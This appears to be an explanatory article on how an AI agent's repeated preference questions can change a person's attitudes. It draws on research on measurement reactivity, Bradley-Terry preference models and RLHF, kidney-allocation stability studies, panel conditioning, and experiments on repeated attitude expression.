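# Limits on how many questions an AI agent can ask a human before the human's attitudes change

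## Background: how asking about a preference can change it

An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf has to know what that person wants, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. But a question can make people think about something they had never considered, and this may change their view. If that happens, their answers to the agent's later questions will partly reflect the influence of its earlier ones.

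Suppose Anna is looking for a job, and an AI assistant asks her to choose between two jobs in each of twenty questions to learn how she weighs salary against time with her family. In the second question, one job pays $75,000 and gets her home at seven, and the other pays $60,000 and gets her home at five. She picks the better-paid one. Question nineteen repeats the choice, and she picks the job that gets her home earlier. Nothing in her life has changed in the fifteen minutes between. Perhaps the questions made her picture her children's bedtime, and she now cares more about evenings than she did. Perhaps she got bored and clicked whichever answer was nearest. Or perhaps she never had a view about this trade-off and made one up both times.

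Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), described this problem in a 2019 research agenda. He hoped to combine a person's many small preferences, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, into one function that an AI could safely pursue. People have only a few of these preferences in mind at any moment, so someone has to ask about the rest. Armstrong warned that asking can steer a person's thoughts and even create new preferences, and that more interaction allows more extreme ones. He proposed relying on short questions that disturb the person as little as possible.

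### What the terms mean

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, more or less favourable and more or less firmly held. *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* (Fishman, Yang and Mandell, 2021) describes the standard way to measure how favourable an attitude is. Researchers ask people to rate an action on five- or seven-point scales between opposites such as harmful and beneficial, then combine the ratings into one number. The action has to be specific, because attitudes towards a general object or idea predict behaviour poorly. Knowing that Anna feels warmly about "family" would do little to help the assistant predict whether she would turn down a job with long hours.

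The strength of an attitude, meaning how firmly a person holds it, is separate from how much they like or dislike something. Two people can dislike commuting equally, but one of them may drop the opinion after a single conversation. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* describes strong attitudes as ones that last, resist pressure, and affect what people do and how they handle new information.

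A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and elicitation means finding out a person's preferences by asking them questions. The size of a change in someone's attitude does not determine whether their preference changes. If Anna likes two jobs about equally, a tiny shift in her attitude towards working late evenings can reverse her preference, but if she much prefers one of them, even a large shift may not.

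Reactivity is a change in attitudes, answers or behaviour caused by the asking itself. It worries medical researchers because they usually assume that measuring patients during a trial does not affect later measurements. In *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) describe the two areas with the best evidence against that assumption. Asking people about a behaviour changes it slightly, and people who wear a pedometer walk more, particularly if they can read the step count. Randomised studies have also found that people who fill in a questionnaire about the consequences of an illness report more anxiety than people who do not. French, Miles and colleagues think the resulting bias is often small enough to ignore in a trial. This is somewhat reassuring, but a trial with a few questionnaires is a poor guide to the effects of an assistant that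 might question one person every day.

More questions may not always cause more reactivity, although Armstrong's warning suggests they would. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* studied people who answered the same questions repeatedly during their daily lives. Participants' emotional clarity, roughly their ability to tell what they were feeling, increased over time. The increase did not depend on how often the prompts came, although more prompts per day had been expected to make people monitor themselves more and so change more. One study of feelings can't settle the matter for preferences, but it suggests that the number of questions may be a crude predictor of their effect.

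Later answers are contaminated when, because of reactivity, they no longer reflect the attitude the questioner set out to measure. (French and colleagues use "contamination" differently, to mean a control group's accidental exposure to part of the treatment in a medical trial.) Reactivity does not always contaminate answers. An answer that the questions helped to shape may be the right one for learning what Anna thinks after going over the trade-off carefully, but it is misleading if the aim is to learn what she thought before the conversation.

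### How a machine learns from answers

Most methods start with pairwise comparisons like Anna's, in which the system shows two options and the person picks one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual formal model in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each option is a list of features, here salary and hours at home. A utility function, *u*, assigns each option a number, and the person prefers the option with the higher number. In the simplest version, the utility is a weighted sum of the features. The learner has no direct access to the weights, so it estimates which weights would best explain the person's choices.

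Since nobody answers with perfect consistency, the learner also needs some account of error. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person chooses A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The chance that the person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two options' utilities. If the utilities are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If A's utility is one unit higher, the person chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is three units higher, 95% of the time. The person's answers are therefore less consistent when the utilities are close.

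Suppose each extra $1,000 of salary is worth 0.1 units to Anna and each extra hour at home in the evening is worth 0.5. The better-paid job gains 1.5 units from its salary, and the other gains 1.0 from its two hours. The difference is 0.5, so she should choose the better-paid job about 62% of the time. Her reversal is then unsurprising, because two answers to the same question would disagree 47% of the time even if her weights never changed. Now suppose the questions did raise the value of an hour from 0.5 to 1.0. The difference becomes −0.5, and she chooses the better-paid job only 38% of the time. A learner fitted to equal numbers of answers from before and after the change, assuming one set of weights throughout, would estimate her probability of choosing the better-paid job at about 50%. That estimate would imply that Anna doesn't mind which job she gets, although she leaned toward the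 better-paid job before the change and toward the other job after it.

Asking about random pairs wastes a lot of questions, so many systems use active learning, which means using earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. After each answer, the system updates its estimate using all the answers so far and picks the next pair. Keswani and colleagues tested two ways of picking. One takes the pair for which the current estimate gives the least certain prediction. The other keeps a range of plausible utility functions and picks the pair whose answer would narrow that range the most. If Anna has already turned down an extra hour at home for $15,000, the assistant might next try $10,000. As a side effect, the questions tend to move towards pairs of options that the person values about equally, where the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the least consistent answers.

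Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same idea to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Training adjusts the scores so that the differences between them match people's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. RLHF is now only one part of the final stage of training, and other AI systems now make some of the judgements people used to make, but leading laboratories still value human comparisons.

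These methods usually assume that all the answers come from one fixed source plus random error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this assumption for language models as a single reward function where, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the difference in reward determines the probability of each choice. The formula includes neither the time nor the number of questions already answered. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that alignment methods in general model people's preferences with one static function, even though preferences change and AI systems can influence them.

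Researchers know this is a simplification, and the formula often works well anyway. The harm depends on how much a person's preferences change and when. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who switched to new weights partway through a series of up to fifty comparisons. When the options had five features, the better of the two active methods recovered. Even after a switch to completely unrelated weights, it was beating random questions again within about twenty answers. With ten features it often failed to recover. After a drastic or late change, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it had based its new questions on answers that were no longer true. The people were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real people's preferences change this much. Little seems to be known about this in RLHF. Lambert notes that labellers' preferences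 may shift as they work through many examples, while the method treats each example as independent. Lambert also lists the effect of repetitive labelling on preferences among the field's open questions.

### Four things that can change

A study of kidney allocation best illustrates what may lie behind a changed answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated comparisons changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often for the difficult ones. The study had no comparison group that answered fewer questions, so it can't show how much of this change the questioning caused. It does show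 that people's answers change in different ways, at least four of which are worth distinguishing.

Anna's attitude itself may have changed, so that she now sincerely values her evenings more. Rest or closer concentration won't bring the old attitude back, and averaging her early and late answers would wrongly suggest that she leans neither way. Somebody has to decide which attitude should count. If it is the earlier one, the assistant has to learn it from the first few questions. If it is the later one, the assistant can give recent answers more weight and treat the early questions as a kind of preparation.

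**The strength of the attitude.** Anna could still prefer the better-paid job but become more certain about it. If both of her weights triple, her chance of choosing that job rises from 62% to 82%, though she trades money against time exactly as before. The learner would see steadier answers and might count this as success, because firmer conviction and more careful answering look the same in the formula. But stronger attitudes are more resistant to change, as *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* points out, so Anna may now find it harder to reconsider. The assistant should therefore ask how sure she is at the outset, and stop returning to an opinion it has already learned.

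Answering many questions may change how a person decides. After a dozen, Anna may stop weighing trade-offs and adopt a rule that she must be home by six, whatever the pay. Something like this seems to have happened to many people in the kidney study, where those with the most consistent answers relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and wanted to save effort, in which case a learner should discount their later answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. The assistant could also ask Anna a different kind of question to see whether she still follows the rule.

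Long questionnaires tire people and can reduce their **willingness to answer with care**. French and colleagues list fatigue and falling response rates among the reasons to measure less. In the kidney study, 1,410 people took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and only 132 of those finished all five sessions. This is probably the easiest of the four problems to fix. Anna still holds the same attitude, and a break, a shorter session or a few attention checks, combined with learning methods that tolerate some random answers, should let the agent measure it.

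An assistant that mistakes a real change in Anna's preferences for carelessness will repeat its questions to average out the error, which may change her preferences further. Even for one person and one subject, the number of questions an agent can ask depends on what it needs to learn. Anna might feel noticeably surer of herself by the fourth question, settle on her rule at the eighth, and still answer all twenty with care. An assistant that only needs attentive answers could then ask all twenty, but one that needs to know how she weighed the two things before she had a rule should stop at seven.

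## How to tell a change caused by asking from noise

Anna may reverse her choice between two jobs for reasons unrelated to the assistant's questions. The choice was close, so she may simply have answered differently the second time. If a week has passed, her father may have fallen ill, which would make free evenings more valuable to her. Or she may have thought the matter over without prompting. Her answers alone can't show which of these happened.

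Random error alone produces many changed answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but developers train language models on similar comparisons. If every changed answer were counted as a changed preference, about a third of these people's preferences would appear to have changed in three days.

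Counting reversals is also a poor way to detect a real change, and it is better to look at which way the answers moved. In the earlier example, two of Anna's answers disagree 47% of the time even if her weights never change. If the questions double the value she puts on an hour at home, an answer from before the change and one from after it will disagree 53% of the time, only six points more. Yet the same change reverses her preference, reducing the share of her answers that favour the better-paid job by 24 points, from 62% to 38%.

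People's ratings can shift after they make a choice even when their preferences haven't changed. For decades, psychologists have tested whether choosing changes preferences by having people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn that researchers kept using this design after Chen and Risen had pointed out a serious flaw in it. Suppose Anna values one holiday at 7 and another at 5, but her hasty first ratings put both at 6. She will probably choose the one she values more, and her second ratings will on average be 7 and 5. The ratings have moved two points apart although her preferences never changed. Researchers can check for this by having some people give both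 sets of ratings before they choose. If their ratings move apart just as much, the choice can't be the cause.

Ordinary reconsideration is harder to separate from reactivity, because a question can prompt it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six scenarios in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. When they asked again about a week later, between 8% and 20% of people had moved to the opposite side of the scale, depending on the scenario. Most of these people don't seem to have reasoned their way to a new view. Those who had switched sides once were more likely than others to switch again in a third round, and only 19% of the first set of reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the scenarios had changed their mind. But nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the scenarios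 or discussed them outside the study, which few would have done if nobody had asked. Any changes that resulted were reactions to the survey, even if they were also reasonable.

### Comparing people who were asked with people who were not

The most direct solution is to withhold the questions from a randomly chosen group. Suppose a coin toss decides which of a few thousand job seekers answer twenty questions about salary and evenings today. Next week, all of them answer one final question on the subject. Both groups live through the same week and are, on average, equally prone to random error and second thoughts. If their final answers differ by more than chance would explain, the twenty questions caused the difference.

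Random error doesn't bias this comparison, but it means that detecting small shifts takes large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,560 people in each group. The comparison can also miss changes that cancel out. If the questions make some people care more about their evenings and others care more about money, the group averages may be identical. Because the comparison measures only an average effect, it can't show whether Anna is one of the people whose views changed. An assistant that knows only Anna couldn't run such an experiment, though a company whose assistant has many users could.

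The effect of asking is harder to isolate when something else happens between the first questions and the last, as it usually does with an assistant that also gives information and advice. The Solomon four-group design deals with this by randomising twice. Suppose researchers want to know whether an article about long working hours affects which job people choose. A random half of the participants first answer twenty questions about jobs. A random half of each group then read the article, and everyone chooses between Anna's two jobs. The invented figures below give the percentage who choose the job with the earlier finish.

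| | Read the article | Did not read it | Effect of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions first | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Answered no questions first | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Effect of the questions | 15 points | 5 points | |

Among people who didn't read the article, the questions alone raised the percentage who chose the earlier finish from 45% to 50%. Among people who weren't questioned first, the article raised it from 45% to 55%. If the two effects added up, 60% of the people who had both would choose the earlier finish. The actual figure was 70%, so the combination accounts for another 10 points. Perhaps the questions made people notice how the article applied to them. An ordinary trial, which would question everyone at the start, would show a 20-point effect for the article, twice its effect on people who weren't questioned first.

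*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed four-group trials that measured behaviour outside the laboratory, and found only ten that met its criteria. These trials gave inconsistent evidence that questions alone changed behaviour, and little evidence that questions altered the effect of the treatment. The main exception was a Norwegian study that trained students to give sex education to their peers. Six months later, among students who had first filled in an 80-item questionnaire, 70% of the trained group and 51% of the untrained group reported using a condom the last time they had sex. Among students who had not filled it in, the figures were 43% and 52%. The training seemed to increase condom use only among students who had answered the questionnaire first. However, the smallest group had just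 49 people, the groups seem to have lost members at different rates, and after a year the differences were no longer statistically significant.

A trial of health education among Cherokee women found the opposite pattern. The education raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 points among women interviewed beforehand and by 13 points among women who were not. The trial found no significant interaction between the interview and the education, so the difference may well be due to chance. Still, there is no reason to assume that asking first always makes people more open to what follows.

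### Adding fresh respondents, or extra questions

In panel surveys, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. They call changes caused by the interviews themselves "panel conditioning." Few panels set aside a comparison group at the start, but researchers can recruit new people later and compare their answers with those of existing members.

*Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) compares repeat respondents with new ones in the Netherlands. In 2004, 7.6% of respondents had heard of Stichting Pensioenkijker, a foundation that informs people about pensions. A year later, 16.5% of the same people had heard of it, but only 11.3% of people who had not taken the first survey. The foundation had therefore become better known by 3.7 percentage points, and the other 5.2 points of the rise among repeat respondents needed another explanation.

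Conditioning is one possible explanation, but 10.7% of the original respondents had dropped out, and they may have been the ones who paid least attention to pensions. Das and colleagues calculated how much this could matter in the extreme case, where nobody of the kind who drops out had heard of the foundation. The fresh sample represents the whole population, including the kind of people who drop out, and 11.3% of it had heard of the foundation. In the extreme case, all of that 11.3% would be among the 89.3% who stayed, so without conditioning the figure for the stayers would be 11.3 / 0.893, or 12.6%. The panel's actual figure was 16.5%, which leaves 3.9 points for conditioning, more than sampling error would explain. The same method was less conclusive for a question about *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. For that question, 18.8% of people had dropped out, and the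 extreme case left only about one point, which could easily be zero.

The effect on the pension question is unsurprising, because the first survey had told people the foundation's name. Das and colleagues found no significant conditioning in questions about attitudes, behaviour or expectations, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. For the question about Turkey joining the European Union, they estimated an effect of 1.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the data are consistent with anything from roughly −3 to +6 points, including an effect as large as the one for the pension foundation.

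*Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared the answers of 981 experienced and 2,809 new respondents to nine questions and found conditioning only on knowledge questions. In *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, new respondents chose "don't know" significantly more often, but the preferences people expressed did not differ systematically. Surveys like these probably don't change the average attitude much, but they may make people readier to give an answer, which an assistant could easily mistake for a firmer opinion.

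Where a panel has no fresh respondents, researchers sometimes compare members who have completed different numbers of surveys. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* did this with Austrian voters, some of whom had taken part in 23 rounds. But someone who completes 23 surveys about politics is probably more patient, and more interested in politics, than someone who completes three. Randomly assigning people to answer different numbers of questions avoids this problem and comes closest to showing what an assistant needs to know.

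*Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment of this kind in Germany. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers invited 5,598 members of an existing panel to take a ten-minute survey, mostly about the pandemic, every week for 16 weeks. Another 799 members, chosen at random, continued with their usual survey every two months. The researchers used 112 tests to compare the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

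Of these, 21 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about six, since each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. Five differences remained after a strict correction for the number of tests and controls for age, education and similar characteristics. People who had taken the extra surveys felt less personally threatened by COVID-19 and thought themselves less likely to catch it, but were more concerned about it in general. They were also more in favour of giving Germany's states greater powers in a pandemic, and reported feeling less depressed. The shifts were small, such as 0.8 points on an 11-point scale for personal threat.

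Cornesse and colleagues conclude that conditioning was a minor issue and that most of the 21 differences were probably false alarms, which may be slightly too dismissive. Before the correction, 36% of the tests on questions that mentioned COVID-19 showed a difference, compared with 21% for other questions taken from the weekly surveys and 11% for unrelated ones. Reactivity, unlike false alarms, would produce this pattern, but the tests overlap too much for it to be decisive. A correction strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms will also remove some small real effects.

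The experiment is of limited use for setting a maximum number of questions. Everyone in it had already received at least ten rounds of the panel's surveys, so it measured the effect of more questions on people who were used to them. It also compared only two amounts, which can show that extra questions matter but not how many it takes before they do. To find that number, researchers would have to randomly assign people to, say, 0, 5, 10 or 20 questions, and then ask everyone the same final question.

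### The kidney-allocation studies

The best data on how one person's answers vary over a long series of comparisons come from the kidney study described earlier and a smaller one that preceded it. Both studies repeated the same few comparisons in every session, but neither had a group that answered fewer questions. Little can change in someone's life during a 20-minute session, so disagreement between two answers to the same comparison within a session is mostly random error, plus any quick effect of the questions in between. If answers from different days disagree more than that, something longer-lasting has changed as well.

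In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which patient should get a kidney in 60 comparisons per session, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers ran two versions and analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in one version and 52 in the other. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time. When almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, roughly 10–18% of answers changed on average. People varied widely, and only 5 of the 52 in the larger version gave the same answers to all six comparisons every time.

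Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. Discarding the quickest answers made no significant difference to stability, and in the controversial cases people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to score the patients, and found that people changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were similar. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change.

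Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people, fewer sessions, on average about 45 hours apart, and two measures of stability. The first measure, response stability, is calculated for one person and one comparison:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the comparison

Response instability is 1 minus this score, and the 6–20% of changed answers mentioned earlier are average instabilities. Someone who always gives the same answer scores 1, and someone who splits their answers equally scores 0.5. With few repeats, the score overstates how consistent people are. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six repeats would score 0.66 on average, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. The score also ignores order. Someone who chose patient A three times and then patient B three times scores 0.5, the same as someone who alternated,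 although the first looks like a change of mind and the second like noise.

Model stability uses all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then had every pair of models for that person predict 10,000 random comparisons. They corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

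If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A low score suggests that the person weighed the patients' features differently in the two sessions.

It only suggests this, because 60 answers don't determine anyone's rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed only about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for real participants and about 74% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people changed how they decided. Some of them probably did, but real people also make random errors, so someone who kept to a fixed rule would fall short of 88% too. A fairer benchmark would have given the simulated people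 as much random error as the repeated comparisons revealed in the real participants.

In the larger study, people's responses were less stable when the comparison was difficult for them, when they considered many features, and when they took longer to answer. All three findings are consistent with people struggling with close decisions, and none requires a change in what they valued.

Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between sessions grew, which is evidence that something was slowly changing, at least for some people. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but random error of a constant size would not produce it, because sessions a week apart would then agree as well as sessions on consecutive days.

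Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures. One group gave stable answers but made simpler decisions over the sessions, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps the number of years a patient would gain. Random error can't easily explain a change in one direction like this. The features these people later said had influenced them matched their choices less well than other people's did, so some of them may not have noticed the change. Asking people for their reasons helps, but their accounts can be wrong.

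The 153 people who scored low on both measures kept using many features, and the weight they gave each one changed from session to session. Keswani and colleagues report that these shifts increased strongly over time, but their measure is a running total of the shifts, so it would rise even for someone whose weights varied at random. These people also answered faster than those whose answers were unstable but whose models were steady. They may have judged each case on its own merits, or they may not have been trying very hard.

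Whatever the cause, the instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained three kinds of AI model on the answers and tested them on answers left out of training. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of this error is unavoidable because no model can predict random variation. But for the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse as they predicted answers further into the future, and this decline was significant for three of the four training sessions. More data from the first session would reduce the errors caused by noise, but it would not account for later changes in people's answers.

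None of this shows how much of the change the questions caused. Sessions were about two days apart and each added 60 comparisons, so elapsed time and the number of questions rose together. Participants might have changed just as much if they had spent those days thinking about something else. Comparing those who stopped after three sessions with those who finished five would not help, because participants chose when to stop.

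Researchers could separate the two with a small addition to the design, randomly assigning some people to skip the middle three sessions and return only for the last one. If these people's decisions became simpler by the same amount as those of people who attended every session, the 180 comparisons they missed were not responsible. Those comparisons probably were responsible if the decisions stayed as complex as in the first session. Both groups would still have answered the first 60 comparisons, so measuring the effect of those would require a third group that took only the last session.

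## How repeating an answer strengthens an attitude

Several laboratory experiments have separated the effect of answering questions from the effect of time, which the kidney studies could not do. Psychologists asked people for their opinion on some issues once and on others up to six times, all in one session. People answered faster on the issues they had been asked about repeatedly, and under some conditions their opinions became more extreme.

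Anna's case shows how this might happen. The assistant asks how she feels about working late. To answer, she has to recall an evaluation, perhaps a mild dislike, or form one if she has none. Saying "I'd rather not" ties that evaluation to the idea of late work, so it comes to mind faster next time. She also remembers things that fit it, such as missed bedtimes, and pays less attention to things that don't, such as how quiet the office is after six. After a few rounds, she may think only of the bedtimes, and her mild dislike may have become a strong one.

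Any of these changes can occur without the others. Faster recall alone doesn't change which job she would take. Greater consistency means her answers agree better with one another, across related questions or when the same question is repeated. Greater extremity means her evaluation moves further from neutral, which can reverse her preference, as in the earlier example where the value she put on an hour at home doubled.

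### Faster answers

Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people state their attitudes in a survey zero, one, three or six times, depending on the issue. They then timed the same people's answers to another question about each issue. People answered faster when they had stated an attitude more often, and the first statements made the most difference.

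Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, ran a similar experiment with 150 students and 15 political issues, such as nuclear power and capital punishment. Each student gave an opinion once on three issues, twice on three, four times on three and six times on three, and was not asked about the remaining three. The researchers varied which issues were repeated how often, so that differences between the issues would not distort the results. Each issue then appeared on a screen, followed by the word "Good?" or "Bad?", and the students pressed yes or no. They took about 1.23 seconds for issues they had not yet been asked about and 1.10 seconds for those they had answered six times. Responses became faster fairly gradually with repetition, with no clear sign that the first statement mattered most.

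The speed advantage also disappeared when each issue came up again soon afterwards with the other word. The students had slowed down on the issues they had practised and hardly changed on the new ones. An assistant that timed Anna's answers to judge how firmly she held her views could therefore easily be wrong.

### More extreme answers

Powell and Fazio found that repeating an attitude did not make it more extreme. Downing and colleagues suspected two reasons for this. First, Powell and Fazio had tested the effect on how quickly people answered by comparing each person's answers on different issues, but had tested the effect on extremity by comparing different people on the same issues. People vary a lot in how extreme their opinions are, so a small effect is harder to detect in the second comparison. Second, people had marked their opinion on a numbered scale every time, so they could remember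 their earlier number and circle it again.

Downing and colleagues therefore had half of their students answer the early questions on a nine-point scale and the other half circle one of two words, such as "harmful" or "beneficial." Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support," and the researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint (0 to 14). Students who had circled words held more extreme opinions on issues they had answered more often. Those who had used the nine-point scale showed no such trend, even though the researchers now used the more sensitive comparison. This suggests that the form of the questions explains the disagreement better than the statistics do, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08).

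If the explanation is right, it matters for preference learning because pairwise comparisons like Anna's resemble the two-word questions. She can say which job she prefers but not by how much. A numbered scale might keep her attitude from drifting, or it might only hide the drift because she remembers her last number.

The two-word result may have arisen because people with no opinion on an issue, such as nuclear power, had to pick a side and then stuck to it. Downing and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment by telling 61 students that it was fine not to feel strongly either way, then having them say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue. The students then rated the issues on the 29-point scale.

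| Times the student had spoken about the issue | Average extremity (0 to 14) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Speaking about an issue five times made opinions about 1.1 points more extreme than not speaking about it at all. Most of the rise came after the third statement, but the averages are too noisy to establish that three questions are safe and five are not. A straight line, which would mean that every statement adds a little, fits the averages about as well as a curve.

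In the recordings, students justified their opinions less and expressed them in slightly more extreme terms as they returned to an issue, although both trends were marginally significant. For example, a student might have begun with "I'm mostly against it, except in a few cases" and ended with "I'm against it." This fits the idea that people gradually lose sight of whatever doesn't agree with their overall view. But the students may also have left out the exceptions because they had already mentioned them.

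The students' attitudes may not have changed. Downing and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn to associate an issue with a short, strong label, which then affects where they mark a scale. To show that this could happen without an attitude, they showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from red to blue, each three, five or eight times. The students named each colour as they saw it. Later they saw the characters in black and rated what colour each had been. Their ratings were more extreme for characters they had seen more often. But a simpler explanation is that they remembered those colours better. Someone who has forgotten a colour will probably guess something in the middle, so better memory alone would make the ratings more extreme.

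Two further limits make it hard to apply these results to Anna. Downing and colleagues measured extremity within the same session and suspected that the effect would fade, so the experiments don't show whether it would last until next week. In the first experiment, about 94% of the answers a student gave on an issue were on the same side. The researchers had expected less change in people who went back and forth, but too few people did so to test this. Anna does go back and forth, because the choice between her two jobs is close. Active learning selects close choices like this one, so an assistant that uses it may strengthen her attitudes less than the experiments suggest.

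### When someone repeats the reasons back

Like-minded people often leave a discussion with more extreme views than they had before. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments and discover how many others agree with them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, tested whether stating one's own view also contributes.

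The researchers formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs, 15 times each, and had 30 seconds per meeting to give their opinion on an issue the researchers chose. A fixed schedule determined how often each student spoke about an issue, from zero to six times, and how often they heard about it from others. After adjusting for how extreme the students were at the start, each statement made their final opinion 0.09 points more extreme on a scale of 0 to 14, so six statements would add about half a point. Hearing others speak more often had no clear effect, although hearing from more people may have had one.

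The effect was about three times larger in a second experiment, at 0.29 points per statement. In this experiment, 44 groups of three talked fairly freely for 16 minutes. One member of each group had instructions, which in half of the groups were secret orders to use the others' arguments, with remarks such as "I agree with Andy," and in the other half were to avoid doing so. Each statement added 0.44 points in the groups where someone repeated the arguments and 0.14 points in the others, which was not significantly different from zero.

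That difference was only marginally significant until Brauer and colleagues excluded one group that had almost nothing to say about any of the issues. The students could also partly choose how often they spoke, and those who were warming to an issue may have spoken about it more. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that repetition causes extremity, while the second only suggests that a listener can amplify it. Brauer and colleagues think this most likely happens because people take a repeated argument to be a good one. If so, an assistant that began each question with "Since bedtimes matter so much to you" might strengthen Anna's view more than one that just asked the next question.

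### Surveys that return to the same people

The experiments packed all the repetition into one session. In panel surveys, months or a year often pass before a question is repeated, which gives people time to forget their answers but also to think about the subject. Researchers have long suspected that repeated questioning affects opinions. *Panel Conditioning* traces the concern to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who raised it in 1940.

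The most developed version is the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. Sturgis and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an interview prompts respondents to think about its subject afterwards, discuss it with friends and notice it in the news. By the next interview, respondents have worked out an opinion that they might earlier have improvised. Their answers to related questions should then be more consistent, their answers to the same question should change less between interviews, and they should say "don't know" less often.

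Sturgis and colleagues found support for this in the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people year after year. But as Cornesse and colleagues point out, the study was observational and can't show why the answers became more consistent. Over those years, the respondents grew older and were exposed to political news, and some dropped out. If the people who stayed had firmer opinions, or would have formed them anyway, their answers would have become more consistent even if the interviews had no effect.

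A more recent test found little support for this effect. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, followed 1,333 Australians who answered the same questions about immigration, national pride and similar subjects every July from 2018 to 2021. The researchers first measured how consistent the answers were within five pairs of related questions. Two pairs became significantly more consistent, one became significantly less consistent, and two did not change significantly. The researchers then compared each year's answers with the previous year's on 28 questions. The match grew closer for 15 questions (significantly for only two) and looser for 13 (significantly for only three).

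This is evidence against a large, general effect of yearly questions, but the study had no comparison group. The pandemic also began halfway through, and it may have unsettled opinions that answering the survey was helping to settle. Pennay and colleagues also note that respondents did not know they would get the same questions again, so they had less reason to think about them between surveys. Most had belonged to the panel for well over a year before the first of these surveys and were used to giving their opinions.

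Other recent studies of online panels have mostly found little effect. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues compared groups of Germans with different amounts of survey experience in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*. According to Pennay and colleagues, the experienced groups did not say "don't know" any less often, unlike the experienced respondents in the Dutch comparison. Pennay and colleagues also describe a 2022 study of an American panel run by the Pew Research Center. Belonging to the panel had no detectable effect on party loyalty, voting or how often people discussed politics, although slightly more people reported having registered to vote.

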